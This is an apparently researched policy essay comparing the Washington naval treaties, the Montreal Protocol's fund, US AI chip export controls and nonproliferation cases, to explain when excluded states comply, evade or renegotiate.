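After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Its text, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), caps each country's total tonnage and lists the ships it could keep. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years.

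| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ships given up at the start | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfinished or planned ships given up | 13 | 4 | 14 |
| Ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Tonnage kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Long-term ceiling in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. When France ratified, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship.

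Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70%, and 1.67 times as strong at 60%.

Article XIX made the lower figure acceptable to Japan. It barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, and Britain from doing so in Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and several other island groups. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes the American and British pledge as Japan's return for accepting a smaller fleet. An American fleet would have had to fight some 5,000 miles beyond Hawaii without a full base. If that kept two-fifths of its ships out of the battle, the rest would be no stronger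 than Japan's whole fleet.

American negotiators also knew how far they could push, because their codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and learned that its delegates could settle for 60%. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, was himself willing to settle because he thought Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. To him, a ceiling on the American fleet was worth having even if Japan's was lower.

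### Cruisers and the London treaty

The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a country could build. Navies therefore spent their money on cruisers just inside the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. By the end of 1928 Japan had laid down twelve large cruisers and the United States eight. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to add a limit on numbers because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers, and France and Italy did not attend.

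In 1930 the London Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The United States agreed to build its heavy cruisers slowly, which kept Japan above 70% in that class for the next few years.

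Japan had come close to its original demand by renegotiating, but the chief of its naval staff, Katō Kanji, opposed the result. Critics accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, of overriding the navy. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced many of the officers who had supported the treaties into retirement. Meanwhile Japan designed its Mogami-class cruisers so that it could later replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones. It declared them at 8,500 tons, but they displaced well over that.

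### Japan's demand for parity

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty. Any member could end the treaty at the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan's notice ended it for all five members, whereas when a state leaves the NPT, the others remain bound.

Japan wanted to replace the ratio with a single upper limit for all the main navies. Saito's note explaining the decision, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Japan also sought to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels" and had no intention of enlarging its navy. Saito told the press that Japan would discard half its fleet in return for a common limit, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*, a newspaper report of the time. Hull (1934) replied for the United States, in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State,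 December 29, 1934*, that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments. In London, The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called Japan's talk of peace and disarmament "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy".

Japan's grievance about status was real. The other powers had refused its request for a statement of racial equality in 1919, and the United States had barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. The published ratio of five to three was easy to see as another slight. But parity would also have changed the balance in Asia. If both fleets had a strength of 100 and the Americans could bring only 60 across the Pacific, Japan would have had a large advantage near its own coast. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and the American fleet was the main outside force that could obstruct its further expansion in China.

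Japan's response to other offers helps to separate the two motives. In late 1934 Britain suggested dropping the ratio and letting each government declare its own building programme, on the understanding that relative strengths would change little, but Japan refused. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that contained no ratio and limited battleship guns to 14 inches. Japan would not accept that limit either, although it applied equally to everyone. Its naval staff had asked for designs of a battleship with 18-inch guns in October 1934, two months before the notice, and these led to the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons.

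Strategic ambition therefore better explains what Japan wanted. The ratio was no worse in 1934 than when Japan accepted it. But resentment helped officers who wanted a bigger navy defeat those who had defended the treaties.

Katō Tomosaburō turned out to be right about the building race. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the American fleet. Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to 30% by 1944, half the treaty ratio.

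### The ozone bargain of 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its own cuts for ten years. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with countries that stayed out.

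The order of the cuts favoured latecomers, but the original limits partly grandfathered rich countries because they were based on what each had used in 1986. A rich country that used 1.2 kilograms per person that year could still use 0.6 after halving its use, twice the limit for a developing country. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one developing country's complaint that its CFC quota had forced it to turn investors away.

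India and China stayed out. India made only about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, less than 1% of world output, but it had the capacity to make twice that and was adding more. The two countries had some two billion people, who at 0.3 kilograms each would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world output in 1986. Their leverage came from the CFCs they might make and use later, and they would have given up much of it by joining the protocol early.

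At a March 1989 conference in London, India and China demanded money and technology in return for joining the Montreal Protocol. India estimated its costs at $2 billion, and a later British-funded study put them at $1.2 billion. In April 1990 India gathered seventeen other developing countries in New Delhi, including several that had already joined, to agree on common demands. India and China also arranged to consult each other before either signed.

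The United States was the last major obstacle. In May 1990 it refused to provide new money and argued that the World Bank already had enough. It gave way in June after allies including British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990). The members rewrote the protocol at the London meeting that month.

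| Complaint about the 1987 text | Change agreed in 1990 |
|---|---|
| No firm promise of money | A fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs, on top of ordinary aid |
| Faster cuts needed the consent of the largest users | Separate majorities of developed and developing countries |
| A ban on selling CFCs to non-members that applied only to developing countries | The same ban for every member |
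| No right for developing countries to withdraw | The same right for every member |
| No guarantee of access to substitutes | A promise to take "every practicable step" to transfer them on fair terms |

Members also agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 in industrial countries and by 2010 elsewhere. This removed the grandfathering, since every country's limit would be zero regardless of how much it had used in 1986.

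The fund began with $160 million for three years and could grow by another $80 million as more countries joined. Its committee had seven members from each group of countries, and neither group could outvote the other. The new text also stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that could not meet its targets because it lacked either could notify the other members. Doing so suspended any proceedings against it until the members had met to decide what to do.

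India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the revised text met many of their concerns. India ratified in 1992, a year after China joined. Seventeen countries joined between the London meeting and mid-1991, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

India and China had refused the treaty when it offered a delay without a fund, and they accepted it once it offered both. That is unusually direct evidence that better terms changed their decisions, but other things had changed too. Scientists had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the trade bans were coming into effect. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told parliament in August 1990 that India's position had been "largely accepted", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions*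 (1990). In July she had said that India could not have stayed out for long and might later have had to sign without any concessions.

### Phase-out, late payments and new gases

The rich countries did not keep all their promises. By late 1992 France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had fallen behind on payments to the fund, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. One business group reported in India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* that foreign companies would sell substitute technology to Indian firms only in return for majority stakes.

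The phase-out went ahead anyway. Industrial countries brought their own deadline forward and ended almost all production of CFCs for their own use by 1996. Russia missed that date and closed its factories in 2000 with foreign funding. China stopped most production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline for developing countries. The protocol has 197 members and none has withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a survey of exit clauses that an AI agreement might copy.

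The Montreal Protocol has had at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers.

In 2016 members extended the same bargain to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their use in 2024, but India and a few others negotiated a delay until 2028. World HFC production peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and almost every member has met its first targets, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

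Money is again the difficulty. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 members approved $695 million, a little over half the lower estimate, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The protocol still links developing countries' compliance to funding, so they have a legal basis for slowing down if the money runs short.

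### What the leaders gave up

Leaders accepted limits in both treaties, so their acceptance cannot explain why the Montreal Protocol lasted and the Washington Naval Treaty did not. The way each technology benefits its owner may be a better explanation. A battleship is useful mainly because a rival has fewer or weaker ones, so Japan could gain security only by making the United States and Britain less secure. A refrigerator works just as well whatever gas the neighbours use. India could calculate the cost of switching gases and the protocol's fund could cover it, but no fund could have compensated Japan for a weaker fleet. Japan accepted one in 1922 in return for limits on American and British bases, and those limits stopped being enough once it wanted to dominate China.

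The leaders also sacrificed less than it appears. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in March 1988 that it would leave the business, and was already developing substitutes to sell. American regulators expected producers to earn windfall profits in the meantime, because limits on supply would raise the price of CFCs. Many of the warships that Britain and the United States scrapped were old, and Congress had been reluctant to pay for the new ones.

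## Export controls on AI chips

The United States decided by itself to stop selling China its best AI chips, whereas the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed as a group to stop selling CFCs to non-members. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip rules and can change them without first asking for public comment.

### How the United States controls the supply

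Besides Nvidia's design, TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines, an advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. This memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A country that wants its own supply of AI chips has to replace all of these companies, not only the chip designer.

The controls depend on a few allies as well as on American law, because most of the companies involved are not American. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC's factories contain American equipment, so TSMC needs an American licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer. ASML answers mainly to the Dutch government, which has never let it sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In 2023, at Washington's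 urging, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older machines.

Chips may not remain a choke point. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because Chinese companies can eventually learn to make the chips and developers need fewer of them as methods improve.

### The first controls, 2022 to 2024

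The controls began on 7 October 2022, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but much the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion, which brought both chips under the controls. It also began requiring licences for exports to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment to the controls.

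BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### The three-group rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three groups.

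| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No quota |
| Middle group | About 150, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | A national quota, and more for approved companies |
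| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and others | A presumption of denial |

Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, points out that Poland and the three Baltic states were in the middle group, not the top one, despite their strong support for American policy. Harithas infers that the United States also wanted partners whose export controls matched its own.

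Each middle-group country could import chips with a total score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double this quota by reaching an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the quota. A company from the middle group that met strict security conditions could have its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

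Harithas describes the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation. The quota alone would not have ensured this, because 50,000 H100s would together perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months if each achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. But a country would have had to devote its entire three-year quota to one model, and developers elsewhere were increasing their training computation four- or fivefold each year.

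American companies could build data centres in the middle group of countries if they kept at least half of their computation in the United States and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that the government was creating an artificial shortage of chips and then appointing a few American companies to distribute them.

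The rule also required a licence to export some model weights, the parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The requirement covered models with private weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. No existing model met that threshold, according to Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt, and the threshold would rise as they improved. A company that privately retrained an open model needed a licence only if the retraining used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*).

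American companies split over the rule roughly according to what they sold. Nvidia, which would have lost chip sales, lobbied hard against it, as did the cloud company Oracle. The AI developer Anthropic, whose foreign competitors would have had fewer chips, asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that the rule was essential to competing with China and curbing smuggling.

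### Withdrawal and replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". This is unusual evidence that resentment among excluded states can influence an incumbent, although Nvidia's lobbying and the change of president also made the decision more likely.

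No single replacement followed. The government changed its policy piece by piece, sometimes in opposite directions.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 sales to China require a licence, which halts them |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales can resume, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
| September–November 2025 | Restrictions on listed companies extend to subsidiaries they own by half or more, then a one-year suspension |
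| January 2026 | Sales to China of the more powerful H200 become possible, case by case |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies need licences even for chips they use abroad |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries |

The January 2026 change ended the presumption that licenses to export these chips to China would be denied. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an American laboratory to test each shipment, and the exporter to certify that no American customer will wait longer as a result. China can receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers do. If Americans bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. Together, those would have ten times the processing power that the 2025 rule would have allowed Poland over three years.

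Under the May guidance, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy the chips but could rent time on chips that someone else owned there, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. BIS moved to close this gap in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, shortly before President Trump's talks with President Xi. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is only about 760 H100s, which could perform about 2% of 10²⁶ operations in three months.

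The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs permission to get chips that an American competitor in the same city can get without it.

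The new rule formally repealed the three-group rule, including its control on model weights. It also restored the older licence requirements for the Gulf states. India and Poland are on neither list and can again buy without a quota.

### China's response

China could not buy the best chips, so it put more money into making its own. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for the chip industry, worth about $47 billion. Huawei now designs China's leading AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines.

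| Chip | Approximate TPP | Position in China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | American licence possible |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | Made in China |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | American licence possible |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | Presumption of denial |

Huawei's chip scores fairly close to the H200 but only about a fifth as high as the GB300. The gap in total output is wider. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei's total 2026 output of AI chips would have about 4% of the processing power of Nvidia's, down from 5% in 2025.

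The gap in models is much smaller. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Publishing weights suits a country short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. Harithas warned that the three-group rule would encourage this trend by exempting open weights, and could leave China leading an alternative to American AI.

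China also has a choke point, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and chip-making machines. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and in October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. The two presidents met at the end of that month, and each side suspended its measure for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) sets out the American suspension. China's controls could threaten factories in Michigan within weeks, which gave it more immediate leverage than it had in 1990, when it and India had to threaten the ozone layer's future to get better terms.

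### The Gulf states, Europe and India

The Gulf states had money, cheap energy and close ties with China, so Washington had reason both to court them and to distrust them. After the October 2023 rule made the UAE apply for licences, its AI company G42 spent months negotiating. Winter-Levy reports that G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for Nvidia chips.

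Trump preferred side deals of this kind to a common quota. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company. Each company's allotment has more than two and a half times the processing power that the abandoned quota would have given its country through 2027, although an approved company could eventually have received more under the old rule too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had recommended keeping limits on the UAE and Saudi Arabia in particular because they could overtake the United States.

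European governments objected to how the January 2025 rule ranked countries. It put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle group, which divided the EU's single market. The European Commission said it was concerned, and argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital minister also protested, and the complaints ended when the rule did.

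In India, an electronics industry association warned that the quota would hold back large data centres. The government's AI programme had announced about 18,700 processors that January, well under the 50,000 limit, so the quota threatened India's plans more than its existing projects. India also had its usual objection to ranking below other democracies. Harithas distinguishes between telling a country that it was never going to win and telling it "you are not allowed to try".

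Malaysia has more to lose from the current rules. It was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, according to Harithas, and much of the demand came from Chinese companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### A preserved lead or a faster rival

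Supporters say the controls have preserved an American lead, while critics say they have pushed China to build a rival supply chain sooner. The best evidence for the supporters is that Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei could supply enough good ones at home. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. These chips weaken the controls, but they also show how much demand Chinese suppliers have failed to meet. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

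The evidence on models is less favourable to the controls. If the training computation of leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation should be about eighteen months behind, and one with two-fifths should be about seven months behind. Chinese developers have done better than their domestic chip supply would suggest, by using Nvidia chips they bought legally, renting others abroad, and finding more efficient methods. But comparing the best models understates China's disadvantage, because a company also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, so some of the gap would exist without the controls.

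The critics are right that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. In 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that October that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. By turning down foreign chips during a shortage, the Chinese government put its own industry first. This also weakens the argument that sales should resume because they would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

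China already wanted independence in chips before the 2022 controls. It set up its first state chip fund in 2014, and the American measures against Huawei in 2019 gave it a strong reason to hurry. The 2022 controls probably accelerated that effort, but nobody can say by how many years.

So far the controls have kept China short of chips without producing a rival able to supply other countries. In January 2025 Winter-Levy noted that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its advanced AI chips. Large Chinese exports of these chips would be the clearest sign that such a rival had emerged, and would give every middle-sized country an alternative to accepting American terms.

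### Rules made by one state

Non-nuclear members of the NPT got a promise of disarmament and a right to civil technology. Developing countries got extra time to comply with TRIPS and a fund under the Montreal Protocol. The American chip controls give excluded states no comparable promise and no conference where they can object. The controls also don't limit how much computing power American companies use at home, and the 2025 rule required American cloud companies to keep half of their computing power in the country.

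China never agreed to the export controls, so it breaks no promise when a Chinese company obtains a restricted chip. Companies comply because they fear losing access to American technology. The United States needs more than compliance from countries like Malaysia, because it wants their customs officers and courts to help enforce its rules. The November 2026 rule relies on threats to get this help. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

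The American government defends the controls on safety grounds. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a copy of the January 2025 rule, cites the danger that advanced models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. A state can also reasonably decide what its companies sell. Winter-Levy adds that the three-group rule would have had little effect on most countries, which have no plans for giant data centres.

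The safety argument lost force when Washington started taking 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China, because the payment does not make the chips any less dangerous. Frequent rule changes do further damage, because a government that meets one set of conditions may face another within months. Ahmad (2026), in the Pakistani magazine article *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, argues that rules so easy to rewrite are really leverage, and that no country can plan a university or a health system around them. Ahmad compares them with the decades of American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear ambitions.

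China has tried to benefit from this resentment. In July 2026 Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, with 29 founding members, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He did not promise them chips, because China still cannot make enough for itself.

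## When excluded states complied, defected or renegotiated

Chinese companies have obtained restricted AI chips despite American controls, rented others abroad and bought Chinese-made ones. Few excluded states have had so many ways around a rule. The table compares China's position with eight others from the nuclear, missile, patent, naval and ozone regimes.

| Episode | What the rule forbade or withheld, and its value | Choke point | Offer | What incumbents gave up | How they could detect cheating | Exit terms | Response |
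|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | A bomb; high value against North Korea | Foreign reprocessing equipment | American protection, reactors and loans | A French export sale; the cost of keeping troops there | Inspections and American intelligence | Three months' notice | Hedged, then complied |
| India, 1968–2008 | A bomb; high value against China | Imported reactors and uranium | Civil technology, later trade without disarming | The demand to inspect all India's nuclear material | India tested openly | None; India never joined | Refused, then won an exemption |
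| Ukraine, 1991–1996 | Inherited warheads; uncertain value without launch codes | Russian launch codes | Money, fuel and a promise to respect its borders | The money and fuel | Counting warheads as they left | Three months' notice | Complied |
| North Korea, 1985–2006 | A bomb; very high value | Weak, as it made its own plutonium | Fuel oil and two reactors | Fuel oil | Inspections and American intelligence | Three months' notice | Cheated, then withdrew |
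| India, 1992–2016 | Rocket technology; value for satellites and missiles | Russian engine technology | Membership of the missile club | A seat and a veto | Intelligence on contracts and shipments | None; India had signed nothing | Built its own, then joined |
| Brazil, 1997–2007 | Copies of patented HIV drugs; cheaper treatment | Weak, as Indian companies made copies | Better access to rich countries' markets | Textile quotas | Published laws and patents | Leaving the WTO | Complied, then used a lawful exception |
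| Japan, 1922–1936 | A fleet as large as America's; control of nearby seas | None; Japan built its own ships | Limits on American and British bases | Dozens of battleships | Naval intelligence, without inspections | Two years' notice, ending the treaty for all | Complied, renegotiated, then withdrew |
| India, 1987–2008 | Growing use of CFCs; cheap refrigeration | Few makers of substitutes | A ten-year delay, then a fund | Their own CFCs, and money | National reports and air samples | The same right for all from 1990 | Refused, renegotiated, then complied |
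| China, 2022–2026 | The best AI chips; high economic and military value | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and memory makers | Older or weaker chips | Some sales | Licences and customs checks | None; China never agreed | Evaded, built its own, retaliated |

Exit terms explain little of the variation in the last column. Negotiators made withdrawal from the NPT relatively easy (Nuclear Policy 101 lecture, 2021), but only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. Japan, under a different treaty, had to give two years' notice and left anyway. Better detection would not have stopped India or Japan, because both defected openly.

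Whether the offer met the state's reason for wanting the technology seems to matter more. South Korea feared invasion and kept American protection. India wanted affordable refrigeration and got money to switch refrigerants. North Korea wanted security against the United States but mainly got fuel oil and two unfinished reactors.

### Protection and technology

If offers have to match motives, a state that wants nuclear weapons for its safety should respond better to a security guarantee than to a promise of technology. South Korea responded this way when it gave up its reprocessing plant. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines this case with statistics on many countries and finds that guarantees significantly reduce states' tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

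The NPT promises states civil nuclear technology as a reward for renouncing nuclear weapons, but that technology can make them more likely to acquire the weapons. *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014) describes a study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow of the technical help that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives its members. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, ran a higher risk of acquiring nuclear weapons.

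Selection affects both results. The United States tends to protect states with dangerous enemies, and those states have more reason than most to want a bomb, so the statistics may understate how much security guarantees help. A government planning a bomb has reason to ask for fuel-cycle training, so the training may do less harm than it appears to.

Security guarantees have also failed. Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, identifies Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as allies that each went some way towards nuclear weapons despite American protection. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* suggests that even a believable guarantee may lead an ally to build up its own forces, because it fears that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war and wants more independence. Access to nuclear technology has sometimes been enough, or nearly enough, to secure restraint. Sweden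 had no formal guarantee when it turned to American reactors and fuel. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates permanently renounced enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear trade, an agreement that Tannenwald says many experts regard as the "gold standard".

A security guarantee may need regular upkeep. In 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly of South Korea's capacity to build nuclear weapons. That April the United States promised in the Washington Declaration to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning. According to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, the promise tempered South Korea's debate over building them but did not end it. This fits earlier research by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who reports in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* that allies judge a guarantee less by the size of the American arsenal than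 by the quality of the relationship and the chance to be consulted.

### Denial and delay

Supply controls seem to delay determined states more often than they stop them. India flew its own hydrogen-fuelled rocket engine about two decades after Russia agreed to withhold the technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* describes the same pattern across military history, where governments try to control an innovation but it gradually spreads to at least some other countries.

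Denying Libya nuclear technology worked. The country renounced its weapons programme two months after Western agencies seized its centrifuge parts, although it was already in secret talks with Washington and London.

Calling states "determined" is risky because an observer can apply the word to whichever ones succeeded. A government's spending, or the intensity of its rivalry before anyone cut off its supplies, would be better evidence of determination. A long enough delay can also stop a programme because the government may lose its motive before the programme succeeds. If a government has a 4% chance each year of changing its mind, the chance that it abandons the programme during a delay is 18% over five years and 56% over twenty. In Argentina, a new president cancelled the Condor II missile before engineers had finished it.

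### Useful states and effective coalitions

Pakistan offers the best evidence that useful states escape punishment, because its nuclear programme continued while its usefulness to the United States changed. The United States eased its pressure when it needed a supply route into Afghanistan and resumed it once Soviet troops had left. India's 2008 exemption also fits this pattern, though Tannenwald attributes it partly to the American nuclear industry's hopes for a larger market.

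South Korea was at least as useful to Washington as Pakistan, but it did not get the exception it wanted. In 2013 the South Korean and American governments could not agree on letting South Korea enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, so they postponed the deadline for a new nuclear agreement. South Korean leaders thought the restriction deeply unfair because the United States allowed Japan to do both. Washington did not say it would support a path to South Korean enrichment until late 2025. Usefulness seems to help a state most when it can withhold what makes it useful. Pakistan could have closed the supply route to Afghanistan, but South Korea could hardly have sent the American troops home.

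Excluded states that act together, like those that can credibly act alone, win changes only when the incumbents need something they are withholding. India and China won changes in the ozone talks, where they acted together and could also credibly act alone. The 122 states that adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 also acted together, but no nuclear power changed its arsenal, because the nuclear powers didn't need anything those states were withholding.

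Excluded states also need leverage that lasts until the other side keeps its promises. The 2010 NPT conference needed the Arab states' consent, but their leverage shrank once members had adopted the text promising a Middle East conference. Egypt's delegation walked out of a treaty meeting in April 2013 over the broken promise, without result. Developing countries kept more leverage under the ozone treaty because they could slow their cuts if the money stopped.

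### Lost markets

Incumbents sometimes loosen a rule themselves when rivals take their customers, as the United States did with drone exports. In medicine, competition from cheap Indian copies instead led the United States and the European Union to seek stricter patent rules in bilateral deals. An incumbent's companies lobby against export controls once foreign competitors appear, because the controls block their own sales, but they lobby for stronger patents because patents block the competitors.

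Incumbents also loosen rules for reasons unrelated to trade. Dalton (2026) reports that, as security worsens in several regions, some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again asking whether it would be so bad if friendly states had nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have also freed themselves from limits on their own forces. Messmer (2026) writes that over the past twenty years they have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties, some of which strategists had come to consider too constraining.

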